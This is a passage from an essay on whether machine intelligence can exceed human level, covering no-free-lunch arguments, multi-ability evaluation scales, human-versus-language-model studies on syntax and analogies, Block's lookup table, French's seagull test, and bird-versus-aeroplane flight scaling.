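They also consider defining a system as superintelligent once a large group of humans can no longer improve on its performance by working with it. They decide against this partly because the definition could be much harder to meet, since people might keep contributing long after the system had overtaken them. They also think it would encourage the mistaken idea that humans had become obsolete, when a system would still need people to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

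Whether the human level is a limit for machines can depend on which tools count as part of human ability. If every tool counts, even the machine itself, then no machine can surpass us, but this is true by definition and isn't evidence about machines. Anyone testing whether the limit exists has to say in advance which tools the humans may use.

### Does "smarter than humans" mean anything?

Kelly has a more radical objection, which applies to human and universal standards alike. In his essay on The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A calculator is far better than we are at arithmetic, but we don't consider it more intelligent overall.

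Kelly is right that some comparisons have no definite answer. Suppose that a human and a machine take three tests, each marked out of 100, and that the builders later produce a second machine:

| | Arithmetic | Planning | Conversation | Average with equal weights | Average with half the weight on conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 62.5 |
| First machine | 90 | 65 | 40 | 65 | 58.75 |
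| Second machine | 70 | 65 | 71 | 68.7 | 69.25 |

The first machine beats the human if the three tests count equally, but loses if conversation counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. Until we decide how much each ability matters, the question of which is more intelligent has no answer.

The second machine, by contrast, is better than the human under every weighting. It leads the human by 20, 5 and 1, so its overall lead is 20a + 5b + c, where a, b and c are the weights. If the weights add up to 1 and none is negative, this lead is always at least 1. Decision theorists say that the machine dominates the human.

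The computer scientist Ed Felten makes the same point with an example from baseball in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because they beat him at each skill. He expects machines to overtake humans gradually, in one dimension after another, so there may be no single moment when they surpass us.

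Kelly also relies on this kind of comparison. He predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do, and that prediction would make no sense if such comparisons were meaningless.

A reader of Felten's post replied that we know which skills make a good centre fielder, but have no such list for intelligence. This is a good objection, because a machine that dominates us on three tests might lose on a fourth. Leike and Hutter prove that if the list included every computable environment, no agent could dominate another, meaning do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because any behaviour, even doing nothing, is exactly what some environment rewards, however badly it does in others.

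We can call a machine better than humans at everything, then, only if we leave out some possible tasks. This supports Chollet's first step, that intelligence is relative to a range of tasks. Leaving them out doesn't make the comparison arbitrary, since few people would care that a machine had lost to us in an environment built to reward our mistakes.

### No free lunch and trade-offs

Kelly also thinks no mind can be good at everything. In engineering, he says, "You can only have tradeoffs", and a mind that does many things will do none of them as well as a specialist. Erik Hoel, who did his doctorate on a mathematical theory of consciousness, develops this argument in a 2017 essay, now on The Intrinsic Perspective. He supports it with the no free lunch theorem, according to which any two methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

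For example, suppose a light flashes red or green three times, and two forecasters predict the third flash after seeing the first two. One always expects the second colour to repeat, and the other expects it to change. There are eight possible sequences, and each forecaster is right about four of them. If all eight are equally likely, neither forecaster does better than a coin toss. But if the light changes colour only one time in ten, the first forecaster is right 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent.

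The world resembles the second case because it has regularities that a good method can exploit. Chollet notes that the theorem assumes all problems are equally likely, whereas the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. Legg and Hutter similarly defend their score by pointing out that it does not weight environments equally. The theorem also can't be applied directly to real tasks since, as one of Hoel's readers observed, it doesn't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems.

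Hoel accepts that the theorem ignores how likely different problems are, so he relies on a broader "No Free Lunch principle", the idea that getting better at some problems makes a mind worse at others. He asks readers to imagine a superorganism fitter than every existing species in that species' own environment. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature but not build one, and Hoel thinks the same is true of a superintelligence. He also cites Julian Togelius, who found that no simple AI player did well across a whole selection of computer games.

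However, the superorganism has a much harder task than a superintelligence, because it has to beat every specialist in its own niche, while a superintelligence only has to beat humans, who are generalists themselves. A superintelligence could lose to a chess program and still play better than any person. Hoel's further point, that specialists will outcompete any general intelligence, has the same weakness, since it also compares the general intelligence with specialists rather than with humans.

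The blogger Kaura replied to both Kelly and Hoel in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura agrees that no mind can be the best at everything, but argues that only abilities that help predict and influence the actual world need to count. Kaura also sees no reason why trade-offs should become severe at the human level, especially since brains face biological constraints that machines avoid. A machine might even escape some trade-offs by switching between ways of thinking to suit the task.

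Kaura adds that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what Hoel's principle suggests. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some brains might be better than others all round even if the best brains face severe trade-offs. Similarly, families with bigger houses tend to have better cars because some families have more money, but every family still has to choose what to spend its money on.

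The point about where trade-offs begin is stronger. Trade-offs are unavoidable only for a mind at the boundary of what is possible, since any other mind could improve at one thing without getting worse at another. Hoel would have to show that humans are at or near this boundary, and neither the theorem nor the superorganism example shows this.

Hoel has since updated his essay. He now accepts that single systems can do very well across several tasks, and he expects to see general AI equal to humans in his lifetime. He still thinks "true superintelligence is impossible". If he means a mind that performs every function perfectly, he is probably right. But if trade-offs allow a machine to match humans at every task, they would have to become severe just above the human level to stop it from doing slightly better.

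### Absolute scales of difficulty

Some researchers have tried to measure a task's difficulty without counting how many people fail it. José Hernández-Orallo has worked on this since the 1990s. Chollet includes universal psychometrics, which aims to measure humans, animals and machines on common scales, among the approaches he rejects. Hernández-Orallo's early C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, asks people or machines to complete sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12. It is harder because it mixes a pattern that runs forwards with one that runs backwards.

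The complexity figures come from a version of K that can be calculated because it also takes running time into account. People have taken the test, with plausible results. But solving letter sequences is a small part of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter object that the test never requires anyone to act on an environment and deal with the consequences.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, made a much broader attempt in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 sets of instructions for rating a question's demands, such as how much logical reasoning, understanding of other minds or knowledge of a subject it requires. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has no upper end. A language model used the instructions to rate 16,108 questions, and its ratings agreed well with those of human raters.

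The group then used the questions to estimate the abilities of 15 language models on the same scales. In their simplified example, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the system will fail, because its second ability falls short by two levels. An average over the four abilities would hide this weakness. The scales also distinguish the level of ability a task requires from the amount of work it involves. Ten easy sums are harder to get completely right than one, but they require no greater mathematical ability. The ratings also helped the group predict which questions a model would answer correctly, and the advantage over other methods was clearest for unfamiliar tasks.

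This approach avoids some problems with a universal score. Zhou and colleagues don't need to average over every possible world, and their estimate of one system's abilities doesn't depend on how other AI systems perform. They also report a profile instead of a single number, which fits Kelly's view that intelligence has many dimensions.

Chollet could still fairly call this a human frame of reference. The group took its list of abilities partly from human psychology, included five areas of human knowledge, and wanted people to be able to understand the results. But the scales have no upper limit, so researchers can use them to describe tasks beyond any human's ability and machines that can do those tasks.

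## Must a machine think the way humans do to count as intelligent?

A machine that did well on all of these scales would still not count as intelligent under the mechanism claim if it did not think the way humans do. The claim is defensible because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text that humans wrote. Human thinking therefore looks like the natural standard for judging them.

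The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf answer this defence in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024). They agree that research on language models has to begin by comparing them with humans, but they treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement. They also warn against defining an ability partly by how brains physically carry it out, because a silicon machine would then lack the ability by definition and no experiment could show otherwise.

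Training a model on human text does not guarantee that it thinks the way humans do. Text mostly records what people concluded, and much less of how their brains reached those conclusions, so a model could learn to reach the same conclusions in a different way.

### Competence and performance

Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success at a task, and competence as the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and an anxious student may be competent but perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply this distinction unevenly to language models. When a model succeeds, researchers ask whether it only memorised the answers, but when it fails, they rarely ask whether something other than a lack of competence caused the failure.

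Things outside the tested ability that cause failure are called auxiliary factors. There are at least three kinds in language models:

- Task demands are extra things that a test requires, such as understanding an awkward question.
- Computational bottlenecks limit how much processing a model can do before it answers. Models often solve harder problems if they can write out intermediate steps first.
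- Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a model disrupts another. For example, a small network may have learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic while memorised answers still get in its way.

A model's defenders could excuse any failure this way. The excuse is convincing only if someone removes the suspected obstacle, leaves the rest of the task unchanged, and finds that the model then succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf discuss three disputes in which researchers tried a similar test. The models they tested are now old, and newer models have changed the evidence in each dispute.

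### Nested sentences

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". Here "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". They checked whether each model gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Without "near the cabinet", the models almost always got the inner verb right. With a three-word phrase like that added, they did worse than chance on the inner verb when "man" was singular and the other nouns were plural. People had beaten chance in an earlier experiment on Italian sentences.

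However, the people in Lakretz's test had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw only the bare sentences. Lappin's *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes how Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with two sizes of a later model, Chinchilla, and put two example sentences before each question. The smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost every structure. Both versions improved again with eight examples, so the lack of guidance had probably mattered in Lakretz's test, although Lampinen used different models. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that Lampinen also found that even trained people performed near chance the first few times they met difficult structures.

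More recent models do far better than people on some nested sentences. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) used sentences like "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" and asked whom the student liked. People answered 32 per cent of such questions correctly, while GPT-5 and o3, both OpenAI models, answered 98 per cent correctly. But the conditions, which had favoured people in the earlier comparison, favoured the models in this one. People saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and had five seconds to answer, while the models got the whole sentence at once. The 66-point gap therefore exaggerates the models' lead.

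There is also evidence that models sometimes guess from what is plausible instead of working out the grammar. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, paired ordinary nested sentences with implausible ones of the same structure, in which, for example, a mailman seats a waiter. They asked the same kinds of question about both. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the easiest questions, with and without a mode that lets it reason at length before answering:

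| Nested clauses | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% | 98% | 93% |
| 6 | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |

Without reasoning, the model relied heavily on plausibility once the sentences became complicated. Reasoning nearly removed the difference, but the model still got only about 60 per cent of the hardest questions right at six levels.

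This result also answers an objection to Millière and Rathkopf's whole approach. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) says that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't apply to current models, because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how they handle nested clauses. But more processing greatly changed how Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled them.

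### Grammar and letter puzzles

The dispute about grammar is about how to find out what a model knows. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical. They also checked whether it gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" rather than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Models generally did better on the second test, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. Hu and Frank compare this with research on children. Babies of six to nine months will look at an object when somebody names it, long before they can name it themselves.

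Newer models have less trouble when asked for such judgments directly. Lappin reports a 2026 experiment in which GPT-4o's ratings of how acceptable sentences sounded had a rank correlation of 0.89 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. Probability is an imperfect measure of grammaticality, since a grammatical sentence can be very unlikely. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may represent grammaticality internally, separately from probability.

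The third dispute is about analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people at such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet. If the new alphabet begins m q a t z, and m q a changes to m q t, then q a t should change to q a z. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse on these versions, while people did about as well as before. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models' ability was less general than people's. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they also checked that the models could usually identify the next letter in the new alphabet, so the models could handle the basic idea of a new letter order.

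Webb and his co-authors replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the puzzles also require counting along the alphabet, which the models did badly. When GPT-4 could count by running computer code, it reached roughly human level. Even if counting is part of solving the puzzle, the dispute was about whether the model could see the analogy, and GPT-4 still had to work out which rule to apply.

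*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) tested five newer models on 1,200 puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 solved 99 per cent of the puzzles with neighbouring letters and 97 per cent of those with letters two places apart. People in an earlier study had averaged 51.5 per cent on the wider spacing. GLM-5.3, another recent model, solved only 29.5 per cent. The old failures therefore don't reveal a weakness shared by all language models, though some still have it. The study used only one scrambled alphabet and six kinds of puzzle, so its results are also limited evidence of analogical reasoning in general.

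### Block's lookup table

It is mechanistic chauvinism, in Millière and Rathkopf's phrase, to deny a machine competence merely because its method isn't human. But there are good reasons to care about method. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour without any intelligence:

1. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible.
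2. A person types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
3. The person replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.

Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. Nobody could build it in practice. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour of conversation uses 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible sequences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say, and one imaginary exception is enough to refute it.

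Block rejects the mechanism claim in the same paper, although his argument may seem to support it. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and then discover that their minds process information quite differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they aren't intelligent. His argument rules out at least one way of producing sensible behaviour as intelligent, but leaves open how many others count. He admits that he can't say exactly what the table lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing that may involve general principles of learning and problem solving.

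A machine can add by looking up sums in a table or by following a general method. A table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries and has no answer for 1,000 + 1, while a program that adds column by column and carries works for numbers of any length. Both would get full marks on a test that used only numbers below 1,000. Millière and Rathkopf accept that the table has no real competence at addition, and they would credit any general method, however unlike ours it was. A tester can tell the table from the program by asking about larger numbers. If that isn't possible, looking inside the machine is a good way to predict how it will handle new problems.

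Demanding generality is therefore fair, because the demand applies equally to people and machines and either could fail it. Lappin makes this demand when he objects that language models judge well whether one statement follows from another, but their accuracy drops quickly on problems unlike those in their training data. His objection would not apply to later models that kept their accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

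A standard for intelligence becomes a demand for human likeness when a machine has to match our weaknesses too. Amouyal and colleagues tested people and models on difficult sentences and on easier versions of the same sentences. People and many models did worse on the difficult ones, but the strongest models often did equally well on both. Anyone who took human patterns of error as the sign of real understanding would have to rate those models lower for making fewer mistakes.

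Madhusudan and colleagues say that a model which truly analysed grammar would do equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. This is a good test of whether the model has a general method, but it is doubtful as a test of whether the model has any grasp of grammar, because humans may fail it too. People often settle for a rough reading of a sentence, and in a small pilot with 24 volunteers, plausibility affected their accuracy, though not in a consistent direction.

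### The seagull test

Block thought the Turing test was too easy because an unintelligent machine could pass it, while the psychologist Robert French thought it was too hard. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), French imagines an island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they invent the seagull test. They watch a seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another. If they can never tell which is which, they conclude that the machine can fly.

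Stones and soap bubbles rightly fail the test, but so do helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds, which all fly. Perhaps only seagulls from that island would pass. The philosophers admit that failing the test doesn't prove something can't fly, since they only wanted a test that no flightless object could pass. French says the Turing test has the same weakness, because it detects intelligence "as practiced by a human being". French (2000) later called it "too hard and too anthropocentric" to be a reasonable test of machine intelligence in general.

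This weakness matters more when the question is whether machines could surpass us. A jet fails the seagull test partly because it flies much faster than a seagull. A machine that solved problems far beyond any human could pass the Turing test only by hiding that ability. The Turing test also gives only a pass or a fail, whereas French argues that intelligence comes in degrees.

French also predicted that no machine could pass without having experienced the world as we do. A judge could ask the contestants to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. People's answers depend on unconscious associations with words like "ugly" and "cuddly". The judge would ask a group of people many such questions beforehand, and then see whether the human's or the machine's answers were closer to theirs. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive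 Turing Test Questions*, replied that a program without a body could answer such questions appropriately, using statistics about text. The success of language models in ordinary Turing tests also counts against French's prediction, although most judges in those tests don't have survey results to compare answers with. The seagull parable doesn't depend on the prediction, because it concerns what failing the test would show.

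### Do beliefs about machines affect how people rate their reasoning?

*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, a November 2025 study, linked people's ratings of AI's reasoning to their beliefs about machines. In the first of its two parts, 129 students at a Chinese university rated the logic of two passages on the same topic from 1 to 5. A student had written one passage, and a chatbot from the technology company Baidu had written the other.

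The 80 students who had just heard a lecture on logical argument gave the AI passage an average score of 3.46 and the human passage 3.78. The 49 who had not heard it gave the AI passage 3.56 and the human passage 4.20. The paper reports no standardised effect sizes, but its figures imply differences of about 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small and medium.

The second part tested the influence of beliefs more directly. It used answers from 204 students, who rated the AI passage 3.36 and the human passage 3.60 on average. They also answered 23 questions about AI writing in general. Their views on the logic of AI writing were the best predictor of which passage they preferred, with a regression coefficient of −0.34 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.54 to −0.14, p = 0.001). This coefficient is not standardised either, so it is hard to say how large the influence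 was.

The study is weak evidence that prejudice affects ratings. The participants were not a random sample, and they compared only one pair of passages. The passages also had different faults, since the AI had invented some of its evidence and the student's argument was poorly reasoned. In the first part, at least 90 per cent of students guessed correctly which passage was the AI's. The averages in the second part seem to contradict the paper's conclusion, because students who gave the AI passage the lower score had a slightly better opinion of AI's logic (3.76 out of 6) than those who gave it the higher score (3.46). A better experiment would give everyone the same passage, tell half that a person wrote it and half that a machine did, and compare the ratings.

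## What does the comparison between birds and aeroplanes show?

French's seagull test is one of many comparisons between machine intelligence and artificial flight. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so perhaps a machine could think without working like a brain. They also fly faster and carry more than any bird, so perhaps a machine could think better than any human. People often treat these two ideas as one, although the best-known early comparisons were mostly about whether engineers should copy nature and hardly at all about how intelligent a machine could become.

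### Early versions of the comparison

Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared thinking with flying in a paper of the early 1960s. The computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes used the comparison more narrowly, to give advice about factory equipment, and drew no conclusion about intelligence in general. His lecture *Computers Then and Now* (Wilkes, 1967), printed in the *Journal of the ACM* in 1968, discussed machines that would assemble parts. He said that engineers who looked to animals for inspiration "have usually been misled", and gave early flying machines with flapping wings as his example. Animals and machines are made of different materials and work on different principles, so he expected the new machines to "resemble machine tools rather than fingers and thumbs".

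In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford apply the comparison to their whole field. They accept that copying birds made sense at first, because nobody knew how birds flew and even the beak might have been essential for stability. But they say progress came once engineers gave up imitation and set themselves separate goals. The Wright brothers treated lift, engine power and each kind of stability as different problems and solved them one at a time. Hayes and Ford want AI researchers to give up the Turing test in the same way. They compare disguising a machine's inhuman talents so that it can pass the test to "gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane".

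In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Many commentators said that Deep Blue didn't understand chess and only searched blindly through millions of moves. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, replied that this was like saying an aeroplane "doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings". He also argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. Suppose that grandmasters mostly work by unconsciously comparing the board with 10,000 positions they have studied. The right position would seem to come to them in a flash, and we would call it insight. A computer that checked the same 10,000 positions one by one would look mechanical, but it would be doing the same thing.

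McDermott still denied that Deep Blue was intelligent, or allowed at most that it was a "little bit" intelligent, because it could only play chess. He agreed with the commentators' conclusion but objected to their reason for it.

Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010) is a satire in which learned birds dismiss the prospect of artificial flight. They define true flight as "powered, feathered locomotion through the air through the use of flapping wings". This definition excludes bats, insects and all aeroplanes, regardless of how well they fly. The birds build the usual mechanism for an ability into its definition, a mistake that Millière and Rathkopf warn against.

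### Two arguments from flight

The argument against the mechanism claim runs like this:

1. Every animal that people had seen fly under its own power flapped its wings.
2. Aeroplanes fly under their own power without flapping.
3. So all the known examples of an ability can share a mechanism that the ability does not require.
4. Therefore, the fact that every undisputed thinker has a brain does not show that thinking requires a brain's way of working.

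The argument against the limit claim has a similar shape but needs different facts:

1. Birds were once the fastest and strongest flyers that anyone knew of.
2. Aeroplanes now fly much faster than birds and carry far more.
3. So the best that nature has produced can be well below the best possible.
4. Therefore, the fact that humans are the most intelligent species we know of does not show that we are at or near the highest possible level.

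McDermott used the argument about mechanism without expecting machines to surpass us easily. Fifteen years later, he disputed Chalmers's premise that people could extend human-level AI beyond the human level.

The argument about mechanism depends on everyone agreeing that aeroplanes fly. English speakers say so, but few would say that a submarine swims, even though it moves through water very well. If "think" is more like "swim" than like "fly", people might refuse to say that a machine thinks even if it could do everything that thinking achieves. The argument about limits avoids this difficulty, because a submarine can be faster than a fish whether or not we say it swims.

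### How heavy can a bird be?

Weight gives the clearest numbers for the argument against the limit claim, because physics explains both why birds cannot be very heavy and why aeroplanes can. Suppose that a bird doubles in length and keeps the same shape and materials:

1. It weighs 8 times as much, but its wings have only 4 times the area, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice the weight.
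2. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the bird has to fly √2 times as fast, or about 1.41 times.
3. Power is force multiplied by speed. Drag grows in line with weight if the shape stays the same, so the bird needs 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3, times as much power.
4. Its muscles have 4 times the cross-section, so they pull 4 times as hard, and they shorten twice as far with each beat. But larger wings can beat only about half as often. The muscles therefore supply 4 × 2 × ½, or 4, times as much power.

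The power a bird needs to fly grows with its mass m as m^(7/6), while the power its muscles can supply grows only as m^(2/3). *Multi-modal locomotor costs favor smaller males in a sexually dimorphic leaf-mimicking insect* (Boisseau, Büscher and colleagues, 2022) gives the same expected scaling in terms of body length, with exponents of 3.5 and 2. The researchers filmed male leaf insects in flight and found that the smaller ones climbed faster and were more agile.

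The gap between the two exponents is 1/2, so a bird's spare power shrinks with the square root of its mass. Suppose that a bird of 1 kg has four times the power it needs:

| Mass | Power needed | Power available | Available ÷ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 kg | 5.0 | 10.1 | 2 |
| 16 kg | 25.4 | 25.4 | 1 |
| 64 kg | 128 | 64 | 0.5 |

This bird could just about fly at 16 kg and could not fly at all at 64 kg.

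Real birds follow the same trend, although they are not exact enlargements of each other. In *Air speeds of migrating birds observed by ornithodolite and compared with predictions*, Pennycuick, Åkesson and Hedenström (2013) calculate that a mute swan, which is about 2.5 times as heavy as a greylag goose, needs about 2.55 times as much power to stay in the air. By the two-thirds rule, its muscles would supply only about 1.8 times as much. Swans have barely enough power to fly near their most economical speed, while smaller birds can fly at a wide range of speeds.

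The exponent of 7/6 applies to a bird flying at the speed that takes the least power. Bishop, Halsey and Askew (2024), in *Flying fast improves aerodynamic economy of heavier birds*, found that extra weight adds less to the power needed at higher speeds, where most of the power goes into overcoming the drag of the body. Their pigeons used only an estimated 6.7 per cent more energy when carrying 10 per cent more mass. This helps to explain how birds can put on so much fat before a long migration, but it doesn't remove the limit, because a bird too weak to fly at the speed that takes the least power can't fly faster either.

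Sato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2009), in *Scaling of Soaring Seabirds and Implications for Flight Abilities of Giant Pterosaurs*, estimated where the limit lies for one kind of bird. They attached motion sensors to 26 albatrosses and petrels of five species and found that the birds flapped quickly to take off and more slowly when cruising. A small shearwater beat its wings 7.5 times a second at take-off and 4.2 times when cruising. For a wandering albatross, the largest species, the figures were 3.4 and 2.7, which are much closer together. With mass m in kilograms, the two rates fit these formulas:

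- take-off: 6.1 × m^(−0.30) beats a second
- cruising: 3.9 × m^(−0.18) beats a second

At 41 kg, the fastest rate at which a bird of this type can flap equals the rate it needs to stay up in poor winds, so a heavier bird could not stay up in them. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 26 to 75 kg, because the curves for the two rates meet at a shallow angle and at a weight far above those of the birds in the sample. The wandering albatross reaches only about 12 kg, perhaps because a bird needs spare power for bad weather.

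The Antonov An-225, the heaviest aircraft ever flown, could take off at 640 tonnes. That is about 53,000 times the weight of a wandering albatross and more than 30,000 times the weight of a large great bustard, which at around 18 kg is among the heaviest birds that fly. An albatross enlarged to 640 tonnes would need about 6 times as much power per kilogram as it does now, but its muscles would supply about one thirty-eighth as much per kilogram as they do now. The Antonov had six jet engines, and designers can add engines as an aircraft gets heavier, so its power, unlike muscle power, doesn't have to fall behind what it needs to fly.

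The birds' limit therefore applies to one design, a body of a certain shape that flaps its wings with its own muscles. Changing only part of the design can move the limit. Sato and colleagues doubt that an animal above 41 kg could have flown like an albatross. But they accept that the pterosaur *Quetzalcoatlus*, estimated to have weighed between 70 and 250 kg, might have soared on rising warm air with broad wings like a vulture's. In 1979 a cyclist flew the Gossamer Albatross, a very light aeroplane with a wingspan of nearly 30 metres, across the English Channel using only pedal power. It weighed almost 100 kg with the pilot on board.

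Before aeroplanes, a biologist could have correctly worked out the maximum weight of an albatross and still been wrong to conclude that nothing heavier could fly. Similarly, brains may well be close to limits set by their energy supply and wiring, but it would not follow that machine intelligence has the same limits.

Aeroplanes have limits too, since a large enough wing would break under its own load. The comparison doesn't support the idea that intelligence can grow forever, and Kelly could accept all of these figures and still believe that intelligence is finite.

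### Did the Wright brothers copy birds?

One objection is that the history is wrong, because the inventors of the aeroplane learned a great deal from birds. According to the forum post *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms*, the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, then worked with models of lift, wind-tunnel tests and a series of gliders. They kept their aircraft level by twisting its wings, much as a soaring bird does. The post argues that AI is more like a brain than an algorithm, just as an aeroplane is more like a bird than a blimp.

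Hayes and Ford make the break with nature sound too clean, but imitation also led people astray. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a series from the University of Houston, gives the example of the vertical tail. Early designers left it off because birds don't have one. But birds stay steady by making constant, quick adjustments that the first aeroplanes could not make. Most early designs also had flapping wings, which have to push the machine forward and hold it up at the same time. This is much harder than it looks, so inventors kept the wings but fixed them in place and used a separate propeller, which was simpler.

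This history weakens the argument against the mechanism claim somewhat. Aeroplanes and birds both stay up because air moving over a wing produces lift, so they share a principle but differ in the details. Someone could argue that thinking is similar, and that a machine can do without neurons but must, for example, learn from experience as we do. Aeroplanes are no evidence against this more moderate view. Balloons stay up without wings, which is some evidence against it, though they can do very little of what a bird can do.

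The argument that the human level is not a limit is no weaker if aeroplanes resemble birds. It may even be stronger, because the resemblance would mean that engineers could greatly exceed the best bird without finding a completely new way to fly.

### Flight has an agreed test and intelligence does not

In *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, Banerjee (2025) uses the comparison to argue that AI systems need not think like humans in every respect. He points out that game-playing and protein-folding programs outperform us with methods unlike ours. But he warns that the comparison may mislead, because flight obeys well-understood physical laws, whereas intelligence depends more on goals, values and context. We want AI to be safe and comprehensible as well as effective, and he thinks systems that reason somewhat as we do may be easier to understand and trust.

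Safety is a good reason to prefer a machine that thinks like us, but it is irrelevant to whether an unfamiliar kind of machine could be more intelligent. The lack of a test and the lack of a theory are more relevant to that question.

Anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground, but people still argue about whether a machine that talks sensibly is thinking. This seriously weakens the argument about mechanism, which needs a clear case of a machine that has the ability in question. Block's lookup table suggests that sensible behaviour alone may not be enough for thinking. The argument about limits needs only a measure on which to compare performance. "Better at flying" is also vague until someone chooses a measure, such as speed or load, and then the comparison is easy. We can likewise compare people and machines at chess or at proving theorems without first agreeing on what intelligence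 is.

The Wright brothers and their rivals had only a partial theory of flight. Hayes and Ford say that aerodynamics advanced quickly only after people had flying machines to experiment with. Bird wings are too complicated to have suggested the basic shape of an aerofoil, but once engineers had found it by experiment, they could recognise it in a gull's wing. So people can build a machine that does something before they fully understand how it is done, and they might then use the machine to improve the theory.

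The lack of a theory is a bigger problem for prediction. An engineer who knows an aeroplane's weight, wing area and engine power can calculate whether it will take off, but nobody can calculate how intelligent a machine will be in that way. *Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the philosopher John Searle subtitled "building birds out of beer cans", proposes that AI should become a science like aerodynamics, with general laws that cover both people and machines. If such a science succeeded, we might be able to use it to find the ceiling on intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score is an attempt at the definition of intelligence this science would need, but an engineer can't use it to predict what a given machine will be able to do.

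### What birds still do better

Hayes and Ford wrote that no aircraft would ever pass a Turing test for flight. Aeroplanes can fly at three times the speed of sound, which is more than 40 times the average speed of the fastest species that Pennycuick and colleagues tracked. But Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish out of the sea. Engineers have since built small flying robots that can perch on branches, so their claim was too strong. Birds are still better at manoeuvring through woods, and they can repair themselves and reproduce.

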